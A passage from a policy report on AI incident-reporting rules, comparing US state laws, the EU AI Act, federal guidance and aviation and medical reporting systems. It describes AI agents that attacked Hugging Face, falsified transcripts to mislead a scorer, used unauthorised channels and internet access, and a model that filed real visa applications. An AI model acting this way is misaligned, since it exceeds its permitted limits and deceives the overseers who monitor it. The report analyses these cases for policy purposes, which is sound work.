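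| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Only some cases of deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Essentially the same |
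| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and Attorney General; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million | Only some cases of deception |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Not covered |
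| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 | None of its own | Only as background to a serious incident |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulator | Set by each country | Not covered |

The state penalties are much smaller than the maximum of about $139 million that NHTSA can impose for a related series of violations. In California, they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

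If the California and Illinois laws had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it sooner. OpenAI had found the breach by August 12 and told the Australian government on September 10. California's deadline would have been August 27 and Illinois's August 15. But the deadlines start when a developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so OpenAI would not have broken them by taking up to 54 days to find the breach.

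California and Illinois also do not require a developer to tell the victim. If their laws had covered the false murder tip, Anthropic would have had to notify officials in both states, but not the Philadelphia police.

### Two incidents, tested against each definition

The Hugging Face attack was one of the most serious incidents of the year. Another incident, from Anthropic, did far less damage. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application, but the copy failed to load. The model then found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the events to the government.

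| Test | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: interference with model weights that causes death or injury | No. The agents copied code, and nobody came to physical harm | No |
| State laws: harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight, but did nothing close to $1 billion in damage | No |
| State laws: loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without injuries | No, for the same reason |
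| State laws: deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No sign that the model deceived Anthropic |
| EU: death, disrupted infrastructure, a rights violation or serious damage | Probably not | No |
| Federal guidance: significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits | Yes | Probably |

The deception test is the only test in the state laws that the agents' conduct might meet, because it requires no injury or damage. The agents that falsified their transcripts believed that OpenAI's scorer would read the transcripts, so this was arguably deception aimed at the company's monitoring. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not seem to apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills.

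The remaining criterion is "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which California's law does not define. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, which suggests a low risk. But hundreds of agents had joined an attack they recognised as unethical, and such agents are more dangerous if they can also falsify their records.

California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. The officials' reading is defensible, but it means a developer does not have to tell the state when it loses control of about 700 agents and they break into another company. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state threshold.

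### The EU investigates OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta gave no outcome for the investigation in their November 30 article.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and copying code from four private repositories may not count as serious harm to property. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice also includes them and gives developers five days to report a serious breach.

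The Act's duties generally apply to models on the European market, but about 95% of the agents on the message board ran on an unreleased internal research model. OpenAI could argue that Article 55 did not cover this model, although the Code asks developers to manage serious risks throughout a model's development.

The AI Office can investigate without settling these questions, because the Act also lets the Commission request information from developers of general-purpose models. Fines are less certain because, under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose them on these developers only from August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack. If the office decides that a hack without injuries counts as a serious incident, developers will have to report many more events than the American states require.

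### What the reports contain, and who can read them

Even when an incident clearly qualifies, the report may be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items for New York.

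A developer could complete this form without giving the model's version, the agent's logs, the cause or the number of tasks the agent had run. Such a report might be enough for an early warning, but it would not help anyone find a cause, estimate a failure rate or build a test. A developer may add what it learns later, but California does not require it to. New York's office can make rules that require follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk.

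Other developers will see even less. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency office publishes only an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes names. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain no incidents if none has met the threshold. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since a report may describe an unfixed security flaw. But California passed the law partly to learn about the risks of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, says the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

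Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must report much more. They must describe the chain of events, identify the model and analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. They must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 prohibits suppliers of high-risk systems from altering a system before they inform the authorities if the change could interfere with a later investigation of the causes. This helps preserve the version that engineers would need for a replay.

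GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office could receive an excellent analysis of why an agent attacked a company without any other developer learning of the fault.

### The White House demands immediate disclosure

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

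It is unclear whether the government could punish a company for ignoring this demand. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. In September, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to controls and audits, but President Trump has called it "morally binding", a term with no legal meaning. Companies may still comply with the demand because they want to stay on good terms with the administration.

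At the October meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process intended to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI.

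NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, and Hoefer writes that the document creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The agencies define incidents much more broadly than the states do, because a control incident need not cause harm outside the company.

The definition excludes some events that Michael's process may include. For example, if an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA do not count the event as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent and its conduct was therefore not the primary cause. The task force also wants reports of hacks and jailbreaks. A developer could therefore have to sort events that look similar into different categories before it knows what caused them.

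NSA (2026) added to the confusion by saying in its press release that control incidents have "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, although under the joint document an incident can occur entirely inside the company. The agents' message board at OpenAI in May would fit the document's definition but arguably not the press release's. The document also leaves a common severity scale to future work, so each company has to decide which uninstructed actions are "significant".

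California's law can give federal guidance legal force. The state can designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to its own, and a developer can then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so and fails to meet the document's standards breaks state law. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal document must also require independent audits, which a purely voluntary document cannot do.

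Congress could create a clearer duty to report incidents. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that it could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system. Thallam also argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards.

Better isolation would probably have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the training that rewarded them for communicating through improvised channels. A federal law that copied existing cybersecurity reports would collect information about the network fault but could miss the model's behaviour, so the law would need to require developers to report both.

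### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an incident. The Hugging Face attack was a full control incident under the federal guidance, but at most a near miss under the state laws because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss. The state laws leave out most internal events because they rarely injure anyone, even though California's form includes a specific question about internal use.

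Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions, and the options differ widely. The table uses the federal guidance to represent the voluntary approach, and dashes mark unconfirmed details.

| Dimension | State laws | GovAI's proposals | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Warn the authorities and inform future laws | Find causes and improve safety across the industry | Help companies prevent and manage incidents |
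| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public to state agencies | Developers to regulators, with outside investigators for serious cases | Developers to affected parties, the government and the public |
| Type of incident | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception | Also events in training, evaluation and internal use | Uninstructed actions by agents |
| How far the risk has materialised | Mostly death, injury or huge losses | Near misses included | Near misses included |
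| Enforcement | Fines | Mandatory, with a trial of safe harbors | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Companies unnamed in the public summary | – | – |
| After the report | Official review and annual summary | Repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Root-cause analysis and stronger controls before restarting |

The nine industries that Wei and Heim studied provide some evidence for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A legal duty produced most of the reports in the American drug and device database, while few companies joined the voluntary railway scheme. If AI developers behaved like the railways, a voluntary channel would receive reports mostly from companies that were already careful. Voluntary reporting can work, as it has in aviation, but those who report there have protections that AI companies do not yet have.

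The carmakers' experience supports the Forum's position. When the duty to hand over defect documents was unclear, manufacturers denied that the defects concerned safety. A near miss is harder to define than a defect. The federal definition depends partly on what was foreseeable, and engineers could easily disagree about that in good faith. If a company could be fined, it would have a strong reason to prefer the narrower reading.

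Another objection is the number of reports that developers could have to file. A developer that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time may find that they constantly try to get past their restrictions. If it had to report every blocked attempt to reach the internet, a state office might receive more reports than it could read, and the important ones would be harder to find. A monthly count of such attempts, along with the number of tasks run, would be more useful than a separate report on each one.

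The warnings at OpenAI suggest that a mandatory rule could help, but one that relied on staff to recognise a dangerous near miss would probably have produced no report, because staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert about agents' messages.

A rule triggered by an observable event, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent, would have applied around May 26, when a team first noticed such access. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack. If the rule had also covered unauthorised messages between agents, a report on the June alert would have been due by June 30 under a 72-hour deadline, or by July 12 under California's deadline, when the attack was already under way. Even a timely report would have achieved little unless the recipient understood it and could make OpenAI pause the test.

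The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for events in which an agent crossed a limit, even if it harmed nobody. Regulators can define many of these events by what the agent did. Identifying near misses in the narrower sense, such as an attack that an agent planned but abandoned, takes more judgement. These seem better suited to voluntary reporting, at least until developers agree on definitions.

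GovAI's other proposals would make either kind of report more useful. GovAI calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, because investigators cannot reconstruct an event from deleted logs. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. To do this, Hugging Face had to rely on clues such as a server name.

### Open models, deployed agents and outside testers

Reporting rules for large developers do not cover many of the people who use and test their models. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and builds an agent to manage appointments. The agent cancels a week of operations, and a patient who needed urgent surgery dies. The California rules do not require the hospital to report the incident, because it has not trained a frontier model. The model's developer must report only if the model is large enough and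 the event qualifies, and without access to the hospital's logs it may never learn what happened.

Fine-tuning the model would probably not change the hospital's position. California counts the original training when it decides whether a model was trained with enough computing to be covered, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's model uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

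The California Legislature acknowledged this gap, finding that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. For now the law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. The federal practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, but they are voluntary too.

European rules go further for high-risk systems. An organisation that uses one must tell the supplier and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so an agent that writes code or answers emails often will not qualify.

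Reporting rules are harder to apply when an outside tester runs the model. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Another outside tester, AISI, was running the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. The California law requires the developer to report, but the developer may depend on the tester to learn of an incident and to get the logs.

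Anyone can file a report with California's emergency office, including a tester or a victim such as Hugging Face. The law requires the office to review reports from frontier developers but only permits it to review those from the public. Requiring it to review public reports too would add little work at first, and would help with incidents that the victim notices before the developer does.

A broader rule could follow NHTSA's Order, which covers carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. An equivalent for AI could require whoever runs an agent to report serious incidents, and the model's developer to supply the logs it holds. Small businesses would need a simple form and a high reporting threshold, because many have nobody who could investigate why an agent failed.

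## Legal risks of reporting, and protections used in aviation and medicine

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details could help engineers elsewhere prevent the next incident, but they could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault. To encourage reporting despite this risk, American law shields pilots who file reports from most penalties and keeps hospitals' incident analyses out of court.

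### What can happen to a candid report

Suppose a software company had sold the hospital the agent that cancelled a week of operations, causing a patient's death. An engineer at the company investigates and writes a candid report, explaining that the agent had cancelled appointments without permission in a test in March, and that managers released it anyway because a fix would have taken a month. The company sends a copy of the report to a federal agency.

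The patient's family sues. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The family's lawyers ask for the engineer's report, and the sentence about March could win them the case.

The company will probably claim attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a company's staff and its lawyers made to get legal advice. But the Supreme Court held in Upjohn (1981) that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the family's lawyers could still question the engineer under oath about the March test.

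A related rule protects documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit, but usually not those it would have written anyway. For example, after a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers brought in the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank had already hired Mandiant for similar work before the breach, and about fifty employees and four regulators had received the report. Circulating a report widely can help companies learn from an incident, but it also makes it harder to argue that the report was only for the company's lawyers.

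Most EU countries have nothing as broad as discovery, but the EU's new product liability directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make a company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

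A regulator could also use a company's own report against it. No general American rule prevents this, and a company, unlike a person, cannot withhold documents because they incriminate it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could use the sentence about March if the company had advertised the agent as reliable. Omitting that sentence from a mandatory report could also lead to penalties. Cruise paid penalties for leaving out of its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

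European regulators can use reports too, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led to an investigation of OpenAI. But when national authorities set fines under the AI Act, they must consider whether the company reported the violation to them itself. American agencies often give similar credit at their discretion.

A journalist then asks the federal agency for its copy. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records, but the agency can withhold confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if the company normally keeps it private and the government promised to do the same, so the agency could probably refuse. EU institutions can also withhold commercial information, unless an overriding public interest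 requires disclosure.

The agent's logs also contain patients' names and diagnoses, and federal health privacy law restricts what the hospital and its contractors can disclose. The United States has no general privacy law for other logs, so a company has to check state laws and the promises in its own privacy policy. A company also cannot rely on privacy to keep logs out of court. In a copyright case, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite its objection that this would invade users' privacy.

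The EU's data protection law covers nearly all personal data. A company needs a legal basis to share it and may share only what the purpose requires. The law still applies after names are deleted if somebody could work out who the patients are. Leaving out identifying details can prevent another developer from replaying the failure, since those details, such as a rare diagnosis, may also be what confused the agent.

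### Why lawyers may advise writing less

Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. The company's lawyer cannot undo the March test, and destroying the report once a lawsuit is likely could bring severe penalties. But the company has a lot of freedom over what it writes initially, so the lawyer might advise the engineer to explain the fault by phone, avoid guessing who was responsible, and leave out any repairs that managers rejected.

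Wei and Heim cite research on cybersecurity by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), who found that firms may deliberately keep less documentation because they fear its use in court. Each omission makes sense as protection against a lawsuit, but together they remove what other developers would most like to know, such as why managers thought an AI agent was ready.

American evidence law deals with part of this problem. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. But most courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. The hospital's supplier could therefore replace the agent's software without much legal risk, but a written explanation of why it did so would be riskier.

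Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes both sides of the argument over whether reporting increases legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, said reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replied that a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements would have documented evidence of due diligence.

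Jeanmarie's argument works for a company that fixed the fault it found in March, but if the company released the product without fixing it, the same record is evidence of negligence. An engineer starting a report often doesn't know whether it will help or hurt the company, so a cautious lawyer will still prefer a short one.

### Aviation: NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

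The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to run it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for it, and anyone can send it a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.

Two legal protections encourage people to report. Under a federal regulation that NASA (2016) quotes in a presentation, the FAA may not use the reports, or information derived from them, to enforce its rules. The other protection matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. It can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists:

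- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The first protection also has exceptions. If somebody reports an accident or a crime, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name.

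Two analysts read each report within five working days and can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. It removes all other identifying details and destroys the original. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. People often act on the alerts, although NASA cannot order them to. After one alert, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one in bad weather.

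Parts of this design would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot can stay anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but an AI developer would be easier to identify because only a few companies train the most capable models. A report about 700 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even with the names removed. NASA can destroy the original reports because a pilot's account is useful without them, but AI developers need the original logs to replay a failure.

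The system also protects people from a regulator, but the FAA's waiver does not prevent lawsuits, which may worry an AI company more. Wei and Heim add that another FAA reporting programme depends on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies, and that some railways left the system modelled on NASA's because they thought it was ineffective.

A similar reporting system for AI might work better for individual employees than for companies. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, might tell a neutral body in confidence why staff let the test continue in June, even if the company's lawyers would never let it publish the explanation. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as the government. The EU's 2014 regulation on aviation reports provides both protections, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

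### Medicine: a privilege for the analysis

Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. This suggests that many physicians fear lawsuits, though stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would do.

Congress protected analyses of medical errors in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal health department has listed for this purpose. The analysis then becomes privileged, which means that nobody can obtain it through discovery or a public-records request, or use it as evidence in court, with narrow exceptions such as for some criminal cases. The hospital is still liable for the error itself.

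The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, other original records, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. In the example of the cancelled operations, the hospital could protect its analysis of why no nurse noticed the empty schedule. The software company generally could not protect its engineer's report in this way, because the law covers healthcare providers and the organisations that receive their reports. The family might therefore learn much more about the software company's mistakes than about the hospital's.

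Courts have disagreed about whether the federal privilege covers incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep. In 2014, in a case about a patient who died during spinal surgery, Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that it does not. The court softened this position two years later. A Kentucky hospital that has met its state reporting duties can now keep the material in its protected system confidential. If the hospital has not met them, a judge can read the material in private and release whatever the state reports should have contained.

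Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the federal law protecting patient safety reports from disclosure did not override this right. The following year, an Illinois appeals court upheld the federal privilege in a different case. A hospital group that operates in several states therefore cannot assume that the same kind of report will be protected in all of them.

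The same dispute could arise over AI. California, New York and Illinois already require reports of some incidents. If Congress protected AI companies' analyses, it would have to specify whether the protection covered those state reports. Otherwise, companies might have to litigate for years before they knew what they could safely write.

### Do protected reports prevent accidents?

Reporting has led to safety improvements. NASA's reports contributed to the American rule that bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to training that teaches crews to question each other's mistakes. It is much harder to show how many accidents reporting has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable".

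American flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, radar, training and collision-warning systems also improved. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* notes that accidents have declined over the past 20 years even though flight hours have risen. Reporting programmes operated throughout that period, but so did other safety measures, so the trend cannot show how much the programmes contributed.

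The number of reports is no better as a measure. The foundation, which collects reports from charter airlines, sees its recent fall in reports as an encouraging sign that flying is safer, but it also plans to check for "reporting fatigue", which would produce the same fall even if safety had not improved. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded flights, and had nearly returned to their 2019 level by 2023.

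In a 2015 review of research on hospital reporting systems, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey found some local improvements but little evidence that the systems ultimately made patients safer.

The best causal evidence in Wei and Heim's review comes from cybersecurity. Kesari (2023) studied state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general, and found they reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had stolen the key too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Such comparisons are more convincing than a single downward trend, although complaints are only a rough measure of theft.

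Unlike NASA's system, these laws require companies to report to an official who can sue them. Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may work by deterring careless practices. The strongest evidence that reporting reduces harm therefore comes from a kind of reporting that does not shield companies from penalties. Protection may still be useful, because most of the near misses that pilots report to NASA would never reach an attorney general. But the evidence is a good reason to be wary of any proposal to replace mandatory reporting with a protected voluntary scheme.

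### Protections for AI reports

GovAI avoids that trade-off by proposing both wider mandatory reporting and a trial of safe harbors, which are legal rules that protect those who report from some penalties or liability. The aim is to encourage early and candid reports. Starting with a trial is sensible because there is so little evidence. To learn from it, a government would need to record how many incidents companies reported before the protection began, and use random inspections to check how many they still left out.

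*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. *Liability rules and standards*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records that some commenters doubted whether safe harbors for harm caused by AI systems would be appropriate. It raises the narrower possibility of protecting companies that share safety information with each other.

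The industry's main concern is that voluntary sharing could create new legal duties. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. That is a fair reason why discussing early warnings should not automatically count as filing an official report, but it should not excuse a company from reporting an incident that the law already covers.

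Designers of reporting systems can easily leave protection until later, as they did with SAFE, a proposed reporting framework for AI agents. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a comparison on a software vendor's site, more than 120 organisations back the framework, which specifies nine kinds of evidence that companies should preserve. In August 2026 it still had no safe harbor and no independent recipient for reports.

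Existing laws protect some information, as the table shows.

| | NASA's system | Patient safety law | 2015 cybersecurity law | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | Patient safety organisation | Other companies or the government | State emergency office |
| Can a regulator use it to punish the reporter? | No, with exceptions for accidents and crimes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |
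| Special protection in lawsuits | No, but NASA removes the names and destroys the originals | Privilege for the analysis | No liability for sharing covered information | None |
| Can the public request it? | Selected reports are public, without names | No | No | No |

California also protects employees from retaliation if they warn about catastrophic risks. It does not penalise a company for a false statement about such risks if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which should help a developer whose first account of an incident turns out to be wrong. Although journalists cannot get the incident report from the state, a plaintiff can still demand it from the company.

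The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing AI companies have to a federal safe harbor. It lets companies share technical details of cyber threats and defenses without being sued. It also protects some network monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that without the act, lawyers could block companies from sharing threat data.

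The law would cover only part of an AI incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could probably have used the law to share information about the software flaws its agents exploited, but probably not what OpenAI learned about the agents' training.

The protection may also end soon, as the law expires on December 11, 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

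### What the White House task force said in November

In October 2026 the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force described disclosure as a national security obligation but named no penalties.

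The task force may have softened its position at its November 12 meeting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. But Emergent is a software company, and its article attributes the account to an unnamed official and dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to November 14, a Saturday.

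Reuters gives a more limited account. In its article, carried by The Express Tribune as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), an administration spokesperson describes options for letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters mentions no such protection for AI developers. EconoTimes notes that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches rather than a new rule.

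Until the government publishes a text, a developer's lawyer would be unwise to rely on the reported 12-month limit. Even if Emergent's account is accurate, it concerns only federal regulators, so the family of the patient who died could still sue, and California or the EU could impose a fine.

### Could courts have the facts without the analysis?

One objection to a safe harbor is that it can protect a negligent company at the expense of the people it harmed. If the engineer's report were privileged, the family might never learn about the March test. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers have already used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

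Supporters of protection can reply that the law need only protect the analysis, as long as the facts remain available to courts. American law already makes this distinction for aviation accidents. In a lawsuit for damages, the parties can use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the Board's report on the probable cause of the crash. Families can hire their own experts to argue about the cause.

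For the hospital's scheduling agent, the facts would include the logs, the software version, the result of the March test and the date managers approved the release. The protected analysis would include the engineer's opinion about why the agent failed, a list of other ways it might fail, and the repairs the engineer recommended. The family would still have strong evidence of negligence, and the engineer could speculate about causes without the speculation being used as an admission of fault.

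This arrangement is harder to apply to AI than to medicine. Hospitals keep medical records to treat patients, so the facts exist even if nobody writes an incident report. An AI company may delete its logs after a few weeks. Even if it keeps them, a family may not be able to understand them, since even METR needed AI agents to read most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. A safe harbor should therefore require the company to preserve its logs and give the people it harmed a readable timeline of what happened and who approved what.

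The most damaging sentence in the engineer's report, "we saw this in March", would still be unprotected because it states a fact. Some companies would still keep such sentences out of writing, so separating facts from analysis is likely to produce better explanations of technical causes, but not much more candour about what managers knew.

Reports of near misses seem easier to protect because there is no victim yet. Wei and Heim found general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, and NASA's system protects only reports of events that stop short of an accident. But a near miss can become important evidence later. If OpenAI had filed a protected report about the June alert, Hugging Face might have wanted it after the July attack to show that OpenAI had been warned. A workable rule would protect OpenAI's explanation of the alert but let Hugging Face obtain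 the alert itself, its date and a record of what staff did next. The rule could also withdraw protection from a company that reports the same fault again without trying to fix it, much as the FAA refuses its waiver to a pilot with a recent violation.

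## Why competitors withhold failure data, and when they share it

Even if reporting carried no legal risk, a company might still keep its failures from its rivals, because reporting burdens the sender and most of the benefit goes to the companies that receive the report. Airlines and carmakers nevertheless pool safety data through an operator that hides which company supplied what. AI developers have also begun to share some information, but outsiders know little about what they exchange.

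### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, make delivery robots. A has found that its robots cannot detect glass, and B has found that its robots misjudge kerbs. Each company would save $3 million in crashes and repairs by receiving the other's record, and would lose $2 million by sending its own. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| | B shares | B withholds |
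|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| A withholds | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

A and B are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is $2 million better off withholding its failure data, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had shared.

Suppose that half a million of the $2 million cost is damage to A's reputation, because customers may take a candid record as proof that A's robots are worse than those of a rival that publishes nothing. Another half a million is the loss of trade secrets. American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because rivals don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify, and a detailed failure record may also reveal how the product works. Publishing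 the record ends the protection, but sharing it under a confidentiality agreement usually does not.

The remaining $1 million is the sales A loses when B's robots improve, assuming a third of B's gain comes at A's expense. If the companies competed more closely and that share were two-thirds, sending a record would cost A $3 million in total. Receiving a record is worth the same amount, so neither company would gain from an exchange.

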